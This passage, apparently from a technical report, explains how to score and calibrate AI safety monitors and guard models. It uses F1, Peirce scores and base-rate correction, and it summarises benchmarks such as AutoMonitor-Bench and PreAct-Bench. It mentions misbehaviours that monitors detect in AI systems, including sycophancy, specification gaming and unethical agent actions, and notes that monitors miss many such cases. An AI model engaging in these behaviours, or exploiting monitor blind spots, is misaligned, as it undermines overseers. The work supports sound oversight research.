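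Log-odds axes spread out both ends of the scale and remove the dependence on coding. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of its complement are the reciprocal, so switching the coding only changes the sign of the log-odds. The lowest group's gap is 0.70 under both codings. But a bin with no harmful transcripts cannot be plotted on log-odds axes. On a logarithmic plot, it disappears under harm coding but remains under safe coding, where its frequency is 1.

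### How precisely can a test set measure rare harm?

An observed frequency of 2% is itself an estimate. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives a confidence interval for proportions that suits small frequencies better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors":

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\left[\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \dfrac{z^2}{4n}\right]}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

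Here *p̂* is the observed frequency, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 180 harmful transcripts out of 9,000, the interval runs from 1.73% to 2.31%, about 0.3 percentage points either way. Subtracting these limits from 100% gives the interval for safety, 97.69% to 98.27%.

The uncertainty is 0.3 percentage points under both codings, which is about 15% of the frequency of harm but 0.3% of the frequency of safety. The observed-to-expected ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.73 to 2.31 for harm, and from 0.987 to 0.993 for safety. Both intervals exclude 1, so the evidence of miscalibration is equally strong under both codings, even though coding safety as the event makes the measurement look more precise.

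When harm is rare, the relative uncertainty in its measured frequency depends almost entirely on the number of harmful cases. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, which is 7.5% for 180 cases. To measure the frequency to within 10% with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 380 harmful transcripts. If 2% of transcripts are harmful, that means labelling about 19,000.

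A smaller set may not show whether the forecast of 1% is too low. If the lowest group had only 300 transcripts, 6 of them harmful, the frequency would still be 2%, but the interval would run from 0.9% to 4.3%. The forecast could then be right, or it could be too low by a factor of four. If none of the 300 were harmful, the upper limit would be 1.3%, so that result would not contradict the forecast either.

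The formula assumes the cases are independent. Transcripts from the same user, or from slight variations on one attack, tend to be harmful or harmless together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Scores for the verdicts

Calibration reports often include scores for the monitor's verdicts. At a threshold of 0.5, the example monitor flags only the 200 transcripts scored 0.90. If harm is the event, forecasters would sort its verdicts as follows.

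| | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *a* = 140 hits | *b* = 60 false alarms |
| Passed | *c* = 340 misses | *d* = 9,460 correct negatives |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 140/200 = 0.70. *Recall* is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, *a*/(*a* + *c*), which is 140/480 = 0.29. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{280}{680} = 0.41.$$

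When safety is the event, a hit is a safe transcript that the monitor passed. Precision becomes 9,460/9,800 = 0.965, recall becomes 9,460/9,520 = 0.994, and F1 rises to 0.979. A reader would probably reject a monitor with an F1 of 0.41 and accept one with an F1 of 0.98, even though both scores come from the same monitor at the same threshold.

F1 jumps because it depends on how the monitor's errors compare with its correct verdicts on the event, and those verdicts rise from 140 when the event is harm to 9,460 when it is safety. The monitor makes 400 errors either way. Switching the event turns misses into false alarms and false alarms into misses, but F1 weighs both equally.

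The high figure is also less impressive than it looks. A monitor that passed every transcript without reading it would have an F1 of 0.975 for safety, just below the real monitor's 0.979, and an F1 of 0 for harm.

*Accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the same under both codings. It is 96.0% for the monitor and 95.2% for passing everything. The difference is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, or 80 out of 10,000, because each hit adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one. Accuracy therefore barely reflects what the monitor does about harm.

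### Finley's tornadoes

This problem arose in weather forecasting in 1884. From March to May, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. He had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives, and he reported that 96.6% of his forecasts were right.

The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. A letter to *Science*, reprinted in part in Ebert and Milne's *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (2022), said that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Finley's forecasts were less accurate than always predicting "no tornado" because he had more false alarms than hits. The example monitor is more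 accurate than one that never flags anything only because more than half of its flags are right.

Finley nevertheless had skill. Gilbert worked out how many hits Finley would have had if he had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so random forecasts would have produced about 1.8 hits (100 × 51/2,803). Finley had 28, more than 15 times as many.

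The same calculation for the monitor gives 200 × 480/10,000 = 9.6 hits expected by chance. The monitor had 140, which is 130.4 more than chance, or 14.6 times as many. Under safe coding, chance would give 9,329.6 correct "safe" verdicts and the monitor had 9,460, which is also 130.4 more but only 1.01 times as many. Gilbert's subtraction gives the same measure of skill under both codings, whereas the ratio depends on which outcome counts as the event, as it did for calibration.

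Stephenson uses Finley's record to show that trying to increase accuracy can make forecasts worse. Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as occurred. If he had withdrawn about half of his tornado forecasts by coin toss, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%, but he would have correctly forecast only about 14 tornadoes instead of 28.

According to Murphy, who later wrote a history of the "Finley affair", the argument lasted until 1893 and led several people to propose other measures. One was the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who suggested subtracting the *false-alarm rate*, the share of non-events that the forecaster wrongly called events, from recall:

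$$\text{Peirce score} = \frac{a}{a+c} - \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

Finley's Peirce score is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. The ignoramus gets zero.

### Which scores survive the swap?

Switching the event to its complement turns hits into correct negatives and misses into false alarms in the table of verdicts. Stephenson writes this as (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) → (*d*, *c*, *b*, *a*), so exchanging *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* in a score's formula shows whether the score has complement symmetry.

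The *critical success index*, *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), leaves out the correct negatives. Swapping the event and non-event changes it to *d*/(*b* + *c* + *d*), which leaves out the original hits, so it isn't symmetric. The Peirce score, *H* − *F*, is symmetric because the swap turns recall *H* into 1 − *F* and the false-alarm rate *F* into 1 − *H*, and the difference is still *H* − *F*. The ratio *H*/*F* does change with the swap. For Finley, it is 20.99 with "tornado" as the event and 2.16 with "no tornado".

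The *Matthews correlation* is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and outcomes when both are recorded as 0 or 1:

$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The exchange leaves the numerator unchanged and only reorders the factors under the root. The Heidke score, which measures how far accuracy exceeds the accuracy expected by chance, and the *odds ratio*, *ad*/*bc*, are also symmetric.

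Two other common measures cover all thresholds at once. The *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random harmful transcript scores higher for harm than a random safe one, counting ties as half. This is also the probability that the safe one scores higher for safety, so the area is the same whichever outcome counts as the event. The *precision-recall area* averages precision over the levels of recall, and it depends on which outcome counts as the event because precision does.

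| Score | Monitor, harm | Monitor, safe | Finley, tornado | Finley, no tornado | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.700 | 0.965 | 0.280 | 0.991 | no |
| Recall | 0.292 | 0.994 | 0.549 | 0.974 | no |
| F1 | 0.412 | 0.979 | 0.371 | 0.983 | no |
| Critical success index | 0.259 | 0.959 | 0.228 | 0.966 | no |
| Precision-recall area | 0.322 | 0.979 | – | – | no |
| Accuracy | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.966 | yes |
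| Peirce score | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.523 | 0.523 | yes |
| Heidke score | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.355 | 0.355 | yes |
| Matthews correlation | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.377 | 0.377 | yes |
| ROC area | 0.784 | 0.784 | – | – | yes |

(Finley gave only yes-or-no forecasts, so he has no areas.)

A score can be symmetric without being informative, as accuracy is. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) examines a different property, equitability. A score is equitable if all forecasters who ignore the evidence have the same expected score, whether they guess at random or always give the same answer. The Peirce and Heidke scores are equitable, with an expected score of zero for these forecasters, but the critical success index is not. With harm as the event, flagging nothing scores 0 on the index and flagging everything scores 0.048. With safety as the event, passing everything scores 0.952.

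Hogan and colleagues explain that if two guessers can get different scores, a forecaster with some skill may rank below a guesser who happens to favour the right answer. F1 has the same defect. A monitor that caught half of the harmful transcripts but raised 1,500 false alarms would have an F1 for safety of 0.902, below the 0.975 for a monitor that passed every transcript.

### Should a score for rare harm be symmetric?

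Stephenson argued in 2000 that an overall measure of skill should not depend on a subjective choice of event, partly because measures that do are easier to manipulate. F1 depends on this choice, so a developer could raise a monitor's F1 from 0.41 to 0.98 by switching the positive class from harm to safety.

Eleven years later, Stephenson had changed his position. In *Extremal Dependence Indices*, he and Ferro argue that there is no general reason to require complement symmetry. They distinguish the *actual performance* of a set of yes-or-no forecasts from the *potential performance* of the system across all thresholds. We should expect actual performance to change with the choice of event, because recall and the false-alarm rate change. For the monitor, the share of harm caught and the share of safe traffic passed measure different things, and a deployer may have good reason to ask about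 only one of them.

Swapping which outcome counts as the event should not change potential performance, and it doesn't change the ROC area. But Ferro and Stephenson show that a symmetric formula may still be unsuitable. An analyst may want to summarise the ROC curve with a score that has the same value at every point on it. Swapping the event reflects the curve about the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. If the curve isn't symmetric about that diagonal, no symmetric score can stay constant along the curve, so the analyst needs an asymmetric score and must adapt its formula when the event changes.

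They therefore offer two scores for rare events. The *extremal dependence index* is

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H},$$

and a second version adds terms in 1 − *F* and 1 − *H* that make it symmetric. For the monitor, EDI is 0.61 with harm as the event and 0.96 with safety, while the symmetric version is 0.63 under both. (These values only illustrate the algebra. Ferro and Stephenson recommend choosing the threshold so that the system forecasts as many events as occur, and the monitor flags 200 transcripts when 480 are harmful.)

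Researchers invented such scores because the older ones become uninformative when events are very rare. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, recall fell towards zero, which they regard as typical of weather forecasts. Accuracy then tends to 1, while the critical success index, the Heidke score and the Peirce score tend to 0. With "no heavy rain" as the event, the Heidke and Peirce scores would still tend to 0, but the critical success index would tend to 1, so an analyst using that index could judge the same forecasts hopeless or nearly perfect depending only on which outcome they call the event.

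Ebert and Milne nevertheless defend the Peirce score as the only one in the literature that suits rare and severe events such as avalanches. They require a score to correct for chance, to measure forecasts against events, and to penalise misses more than false alarms. In their example, two forecasters each get 494 out of 500 forecasts right. Forecaster A has one miss and five false alarms, and B has five misses and one false alarm. Both have an F1 of 0.625 and a Heidke score of 0.619, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B.

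The Peirce score is complement-symmetric, meaning that renaming the event doesn't change the score, but it can still weight the two errors unequally. It equals one minus the share of events missed minus the share of non-events falsely flagged. In the transcript example, each miss lowers the score by 1/480 and each false flag lowers it by 1/9,520, so a miss counts about 20 times as much. If safety becomes the event, misses become false flags and vice versa, but each mistake still lowers the score by the same amount as before. F1, by contrast, counts the two errors equally, but its value depends on which outcome is called the event.

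The weights affect which threshold looks best. If the deployer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the monitor also flags the group scored 0.30, which catches 160 more harmful transcripts and stops 640 more harmless ones. The Peirce score rises from 0.285 to 0.551, but the Heidke score falls from 0.395 to 0.364. Ebert and Milne found a similar disagreement in avalanche forecasts for Switzerland and Scotland, made with a method that predicts an avalanche if enough of the most similar past days had one. The Peirce score was highest when the method required two such days in Switzerland and three in Scotland. The Heidke score was highest at three and five, which would produce fewer warnings.

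Stephenson had already identified a weakness in Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score. When there are very many correct negatives, false alarms hardly affect the score. If Finley had issued 144 false alarms instead of 72, his Peirce score would have dropped only from 0.523 to 0.497. Ebert and Milne accept that the score encourages more warnings and see this as an advantage for severe events. They also concede that it becomes a liability when severe events are common, because a miss then lowers the score less than a false alarm does.

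That concession shows that the extra weight on misses comes from the rarity of the harm, not its severity. The factor of 20 would be the same whether the monitor were looking for bomb recipes or mild rudeness. A deployer who knows how bad each error is would do better to use the cost-weighted scores described earlier. Otherwise, the Peirce score is a reasonable default for rare harm, as long as the report also gives the number of false alarms.

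Ebert and Milne also reject precision, even as a tie-breaker. They argue that forecasters have to fit their forecasts to the world, so the score should start from what happened and measure how much of it the forecaster foresaw. Precision starts from the forecasts instead. This is a fair objection to precision as a measure of overall skill, but it would apply equally to calibration, which also starts from the forecasts. In the example, the precision of 0.70 is the observed frequency of harm in the group scored 0.90. Someone who has to review every flag needs that number and can't get it from recall.

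### When misses and false alarms trade names

Swapping the event also swaps the names of the two error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of events that the monitor fails to flag, *c*/(*a* + *c*). With harm as the event, the example monitor has a miss rate of 70.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. These two figures are reversed when safety is the event.

A similar term, the false-alarm *ratio*, adds to the confusion. It is the share of flags that are wrong, *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 30% for harm and 3.5% for safety. A percentage labeled only "false alarms" could therefore be any of four numbers between 0.6% and 70.8%, all correct for this monitor.

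Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, avoid most of this trouble by stating that misbehaviour is the positive class and writing out both formulas. Their benchmark tests whether language models can recognise misbehaviour in the answers and reasoning of other AI systems. Its 3,010 samples are in pairs, with one misbehaving and one benign response to each task. The misbehaviour ranges from open safety violations, such as insecure code, through sycophancy, where a model gives in to a misleading hint, to *specification gaming*, where it exploits a loophole in how people will judge its work.

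The 22 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates are probably out of date. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The correlation would be the same if benign behaviour were the event, because that would only swap the two rates.

The balance between misses and false alarms also depended on the kind of misbehaviour and on the prompt. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence when they flagged a response, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but flagged many more benign responses. For sycophancy, the monitors missed many cases and raised few false alarms under either prompt, probably because no single passage in a sycophantic response proves that it is sycophantic.

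They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. The results show why neither error rate is enough without the other.

| Training data | Tested on | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Safety violations in code | 0.59 | – |
| Safety violations in code | Safety violations in code | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Safety violations in code | Specification gaming in code | 0.86 | – |
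| Sycophancy in question answering | All categories | low in almost all | 0.64 to 0.93 |

After training on safety violations, the model detected them almost perfectly but missed most of the specification gaming. Training on all 153,581 examples didn't solve this either. That model missed 70% of the specification gaming, compared with 49% for the original model.

The model trained on sycophancy looks excellent if a report gives only its miss rate. But it flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses, so its Peirce score can't be higher than 0.36 in any category and may be as low as 0.07. The deployer should raise the threshold for flagging, but a reader used to counting "safe" as the event would take the false alarm rate to mean that up to 93% of the misbehaviour was getting through, and would lower the threshold.

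## How does the share of harmful test cases affect the picture?

A monitor can be calibrated on a test set and badly miscalibrated in use because the two contain different shares of harmful cases. A calibration result therefore applies to a monitor at a particular base rate. Many benchmarks are around half harmful, whereas most real traffic is harmless. If a monitor is calibrated on a half-harmful test set and 1% of real traffic is harmful, cases given a 0.90 probability of harm are harmful 8.3% of the time, while cases given a 0.90 probability of safety are safe 99.9% of the time.

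### Shifting the odds

Suppose a monitor gives only two scores. The test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe transcripts, and the traffic has 1,000 harmful and 99,000 safe ones.

| Probability of harm | Test: harmful | Test: safe | Test: frequency of harm | Traffic: harmful | Traffic: safe | Traffic: frequency of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 | 900 | 9,900 | 0.083 |
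| 0.10 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 100 | 89,100 | 0.001 |

In both settings, the monitor gives a score of 0.90 to nine in ten harmful transcripts and one in ten safe ones. But safe transcripts are so common in traffic that they outnumber harmful ones by 11 to 1 among those scored 0.90, and event ECE rises from 0 to 0.176.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate and *s* for the score. The odds that a transcript with this score is harmful are

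$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid s)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{harmful})}{P(s \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often harmful and safe transcripts get the score *s*. If it stays the same when the base rate changes from π to π′, only the second factor changes, so

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

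Lowering the share of harmful test cases from 50% to 1% divides the odds of harm by 99. A 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, a probability of about 8.3%. The same change multiplies the odds of safety by 99, so a 90% probability of safety becomes odds of 891 to 1, or about 99.9%.

Swapping the event inverts every ratio in the formula, so both codings give the same answer for any one transcript. The 8.3% is the probability of harm for a transcript with a harm score of 0.90, while the 99.9% is the probability that a different transcript, with a harm score of 0.10, is safe. Both scores are higher than the probability of harm in the new traffic, by 0.82 and 0.10 respectively.

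These errors can make a decision rule block the wrong traffic. An application that blocks above 0.09, the threshold used earlier, would block all the traffic because both scores exceed it. At the earlier losses of one unit per needless block and ten per miss, blocking everything would lose 99,000 units. The corrected probabilities, 0.083 and 0.001, are both below the threshold, so the application would block nothing and lose 10,000 units.

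The same formula shows what reviewers would find if the monitor in the 10,000-transcript example faced other base rates.

| Forecast of harm | Frequency at 1% harmful | Frequency at 4.8% harmful | Frequency at 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Event ECE | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.299 |

This monitor underestimates the probability of harm at every score when half the test cases are harmful, and overestimates it at every score when 1% are. A developer who saw only the half-harmful results would raise the scores, making them less accurate on traffic where 1% of cases are harmful.

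Prati and Johari prove that a monitor can be calibrated at two different base rates only if all its scores are 0 or 1 and never wrong, which no realistic monitor achieves. If both harmful and safe transcripts can get a score *s*, the likelihood ratio in the formula is neither zero nor infinite, so changing the base rate changes the odds of harm among transcripts with that score. The score stays at *s*, so it can match the probability of harm at no more than one of the two base rates.

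### When does the formula hold?

The formula assumes that harmful transcripts have the same distribution of scores in traffic as in the test set, and that safe transcripts do too. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider this plausible in medicine, where a disease causes the symptoms and a pandemic changes how many people have the disease. Flores and colleagues make the same assumption for clinical models, which developers often train on more balanced groups of patients than clinics see.

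Safety benchmarks can easily violate the assumption. Some contain harmless prompts written to look suspicious, and these will cause more false alarms than ordinary requests. The formula would then make flags look less trustworthy than they are in real traffic. Attackers who learn to avoid a monitor create the opposite problem, because their harmful transcripts score lower than those in the test set.

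The correction can also magnify small measurement errors. Suppose an analyst tests a monitor on a half-harmful set and finds that 99% of the transcripts in its highest bin are harmful. Corrected to a base rate of 1%, that frequency becomes 50%. If the true test frequency was 98%, the corrected figure should be 33%, so an error of one percentage point has grown to 17. Podkopaev and Ramdas derive an upper limit on this magnification, which is twice the ratio of the largest class weight to the smallest, where a class's weight is its share in use divided by its share in the test set. Here the weights are 1.98 for safe and 0.02 for harmful, so the limit is 198.

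A deployer also has to know the new base rate, but this doesn't necessarily require labelling traffic. Podkopaev and Ramdas use methods that estimate it from labelled test data and unlabelled cases from the new setting. A simple version works as follows. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful and 2% of safe test cases, the share of traffic it flags should be

$$0.80\,\pi' + 0.02\,(1 - \pi').$$

If the monitor flags 2.78% of traffic, the estimated base rate is 1%. The estimate relies on the same assumption as the correction, and when harm is rare, a small error in that assumption can change the estimate a lot. If the monitor actually flagged 2.5% of the safe traffic, the deployer would estimate a base rate of 1.6% instead of the true 1%.

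### PreAct-Bench at an 8% base rate

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows how much the base rate can change a comparison of monitors. The benchmark contains 1,000 paired trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's actions). Each pair has an ethical and an unethical way of doing the same task, in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics or daily life. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the trajectory will end in an unethical action.

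The main results use F1 with "unethical" as the positive class, on equal numbers of ethical and unethical trajectories. Humans scored 0.907. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every trajectory. If 8% of the trajectories were unethical, flagging all of them would score 0.148.

The researchers chose 8% as a more realistic base rate. It is the approximate share of malicious requests in collections of real user queries, and they acknowledge that it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. They then adjusted each monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right:

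$$\text{precision at } \pi = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

This is the prior-shift formula applied to flags instead of scores. The paper gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and passes 90% of benign ones. If half the queries were malicious, 90% of its flags would be right, but if only 8% were malicious, 44% would be. In the 8% case, its decisions to pass a query would still be right 99% of the time, so a report covering only safe verdicts would not show that most flags are wrong.

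The last column below gives the F1 each model would have at 8%, calculated from its adjusted precision and its recall. These values are approximate because the published F1 scores are averages over the five domains.

| Model | F1 on the balanced set | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.139 | 0.349 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.308 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
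| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.268 | 0.892 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.445 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 0.445 | 0.828 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.878 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.896 | 0.53 |

Gemma3-27B drops from first place to last. It misses the fewest unethical trajectories, but it also flags roughly 14% of the ethical ones, which matters much more when 92% of trajectories are ethical. If only 1% of trajectories were unethical, only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

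One of the paper's main conclusions also weakens at the lower base rate. *PreAct-Bench* reports that reasoning before answering makes monitors worse, and on the balanced set reasoning lowers F1 for both sizes of Qwen3 in the table. When 8% of cases are harmful, the smaller model's F1 rises from 0.54 to 0.66 with reasoning because it gives far fewer false alarms, though the larger model still does worse.

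The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical trajectories and at least 70% of its flags were correct at the 8% base rate. None of the seven monitors met both conditions. Newer models may do better. These seven may also do better in ordinary use, because each ethical trajectory in the benchmark closely resembles an unethical one, which probably makes the false-alarm rates higher than they would be on routine work.

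GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms on the test's ethical trajectories, but its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If there were 1,000 of these trajectories, the confidence interval given earlier for small frequencies includes rates of up to 0.4%. Precision could then be as low as 94% at a base rate of 8%, or 65% at a base rate of 1%.

### Splitting the Brier score by outcome

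Because harmful cases are rare, they contribute little to an average over all cases. In *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) found that models trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability of the rarer class. They proposed computing the Brier score separately for each true outcome, because the overall score can be good even when forecasts for the rarer class are poor.

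In the 10,000-transcript example, the split looks like this:

| True outcome | Transcripts | Sum of squared errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 480 | 256.2 | 0.534 |
| Safe | 9,520 | 107.1 | 0.011 |
| All | 10,000 | 363.3 | 0.036 |

The harmful part measures how far the forecasts for harmful transcripts were from 1, and the safe part measures how far the forecasts for safe transcripts were from 0. Their average, weighted by the base rate, is the ordinary Brier score:

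$$0.048 \times 0.534 + 0.952 \times 0.011 = 0.036.$$

Switching to safe coding leaves each part attached to the same transcripts with the same value. Only the labels "event" and "non-event" change places.

The harmful part is high mainly because the monitor gave 180 of the 480 harmful transcripts a score of 0.01. These transcripts account for 176 of the 256 units of squared error. A deployer who worries about missed harm would want to know this, but the overall score of 0.036 doesn't show it.

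Still, neither part measures calibration. As Prati and Johari point out, both parts are above zero even for a calibrated forecaster who always gives the base rate. In the example, a monitor that always forecast 0.048 would have a harmful part of 0.906 and a safe part of 0.002. Its harmful part is much worse than the 0.534 of the real monitor, which is miscalibrated but distinguishes some harmful transcripts from safe ones. A high error on harmful cases therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor under-forecasts harm.

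Unlike calibration measures, the parts don't depend on the base rate as long as scores within each class keep their distribution, so they are useful for comparing monitors across test sets. But they can miss changes in calibration and skill. For the two-score monitor described above, both parts are 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.09 at every base rate. Yet when the share of harmful cases falls from 50% to 1%, its event ECE rises from 0 to 0.176, and its skill against a forecaster who always gives the base rate falls from 0.64 to −8.1.

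Prati and Johari suggest adding the two parts to get a single summary that doesn't depend on the base rate. They warn that weighting the classes to remove the effect of the base rate generally doesn't reward honest probabilities. Giving the parts equal weight treats the data as if half the cases were harmful. At a true base rate of 1%, a forecaster who believes a transcript has an 8.3% probability of harm would get the best expected result by reporting 90%.

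### The forecaster's dilemma

Using only the harmful part would be worse. On a harmful case the squared error is (1 − *p*)², which is lowest at *p* = 1 whatever the forecaster believes. A monitor that forecast certain harm for every transcript would get a perfect 0 on the harmful part, but 1 on the safe part and an overall Brier score of 0.952.

Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). People often evaluate forecasts only after a disaster, especially one that forecasters failed to predict. Then "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", because nobody checks the false alarms.

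*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting someone to ask whether the sales forecast was good. Even a calibrated forecast will look too low if it is judged only on days chosen for extremely high demand. The paper shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to create this bias.

A review after a safety incident can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a harmful transcript got through with a score of 0.30, and the reviewers conclude that the monitor should have scored it higher. In the 10,000-transcript example, 800 transcripts had that score and 160 of them (20%) were harmful, so the monitor's 30% forecast for the group was too high. A team that studied only complaints about blocked harmless requests would make the opposite error and favour a monitor that always forecast safety.

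Choosing cases by their forecast doesn't bias a calibration check, because the choice doesn't depend on how the cases turned out. For example, reviewers can take a random sample of the transcripts with a forecast of 0.30 and compare the share of harmful ones with 0.30.

### WildGuard on all-harmful test sets

Some safety benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a calibration score on them has the flaw that Lerch and colleagues describe. The study of guard models by Liu and colleagues contains a striking example. They tried to improve guards with *contextual calibration*, which corrects a model's bias towards one label without any labelled data. The method works in three steps:

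1. Give the guard a prompt with no content, such as a single space, and record its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".
2. For each real prompt, divide the guard's probability for each label by the one it gave for the blank prompt.
3. Rescale the two results so that they add to one.

WildGuard assigned the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. The correction therefore multiplies a prompt's odds of harm by 0.995/0.005, or 199. This raises a 1% probability of harm to 67%, and the guard now labels a prompt unsafe if its probability of harm before the correction was above 0.5%.

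The table gives WildGuard's confidence ECE before and after the correction. The last column gives the ECE of a hypothetical guard that calls every prompt unsafe with complete certainty. This ECE equals the share of safe prompts.

| Test set | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts | ECE before | ECE after | Always "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| HarmBench prompts | 0 | 239 | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
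| Aegis Safety Test | 126 | 233 | 12.0% | 26.5% | 35.1% |
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | 5.0% | 25.5% | 55.6% |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 971 | 754 | 19.7% | 18.6% | 56.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 33.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 19.8% | 39.0% | 87.3% |

On the two all-harmful sets, the correction appears to make WildGuard almost perfectly calibrated, though a guard that ignored the prompts would do even better. On four of the five mixed sets, the calibration error rises by between 14 and 25 percentage points, as expected if the correction makes the guard far too likely to predict harm.

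Results from another guard, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, support this explanation. It gave the blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of harm by about 0.42. Its ECE moves in the opposite direction from WildGuard's, rising from 9.7% to 17.7% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench prompts, but falling from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI Moderation. The other four prompt guards in the study all rated the blank prompt as more likely safe than harmful. Like WildGuard, each improved on both all-harmful sets and got worse on OpenAI Moderation.

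Liu and colleagues also tried *batch calibration*, which divides the guard's probabilities by their averages over the whole test set instead of by its probabilities for a blank prompt. On an all-harmful set, a good guard's average probability of harm should be high, but the method treats this as bias and corrects for it. It raises WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 30.6% on HarmBench prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in class mix explain the method's weak results.

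They conclude that contextual calibration works well for prompts, because it lowers the average ECE of every guard except WildGuard. That average gives equal weight to all seven test sets, including the two that contain only harmful prompts. Over the five mixed sets alone, contextual calibration raises the average ECE of four of the six guards. WildGuard's rises from 18.1% to 33.7%, while those of Llama-Guard2, Llama-Guard3 and Aegis-Guard-Permissive increase slightly. Only Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive still improve.

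## Does a monitor answer consistently when asked about safety instead of harm?

A monitor may answer inconsistently when asked about safety instead of harm. A language model can give a transcript a 0.30 probability of being harmful and, when asked separately, a 0.85 probability of being safe. Researchers have measured such inconsistencies in several models, though on subjects other than safety. An inconsistent monitor produces two sets of forecasts, so its calibration depends on which question the developer asked.

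### Relabelling an answer and asking a new question

An analyst can change the event from "harmful" to "safe" after the monitor has run by subtracting each stored score from one, which leaves calibration unchanged. But if the analyst rewrites the monitor's instruction to ask about safety, the model processes a different text, and its new score may not equal one minus the original.

Some researchers ask the judge about harm, and others ask about safety. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) answers "yes" if a response gives harmful help, while the judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) answers "YES" if the content is harmless. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one of these prompts may not give it a probability of 0.1 under the other for the same text.

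*Negation complementarity* is the requirement that the two answers sum to one:

$$p_{\text{harm}} + p_{\text{safe}} = 1.$$

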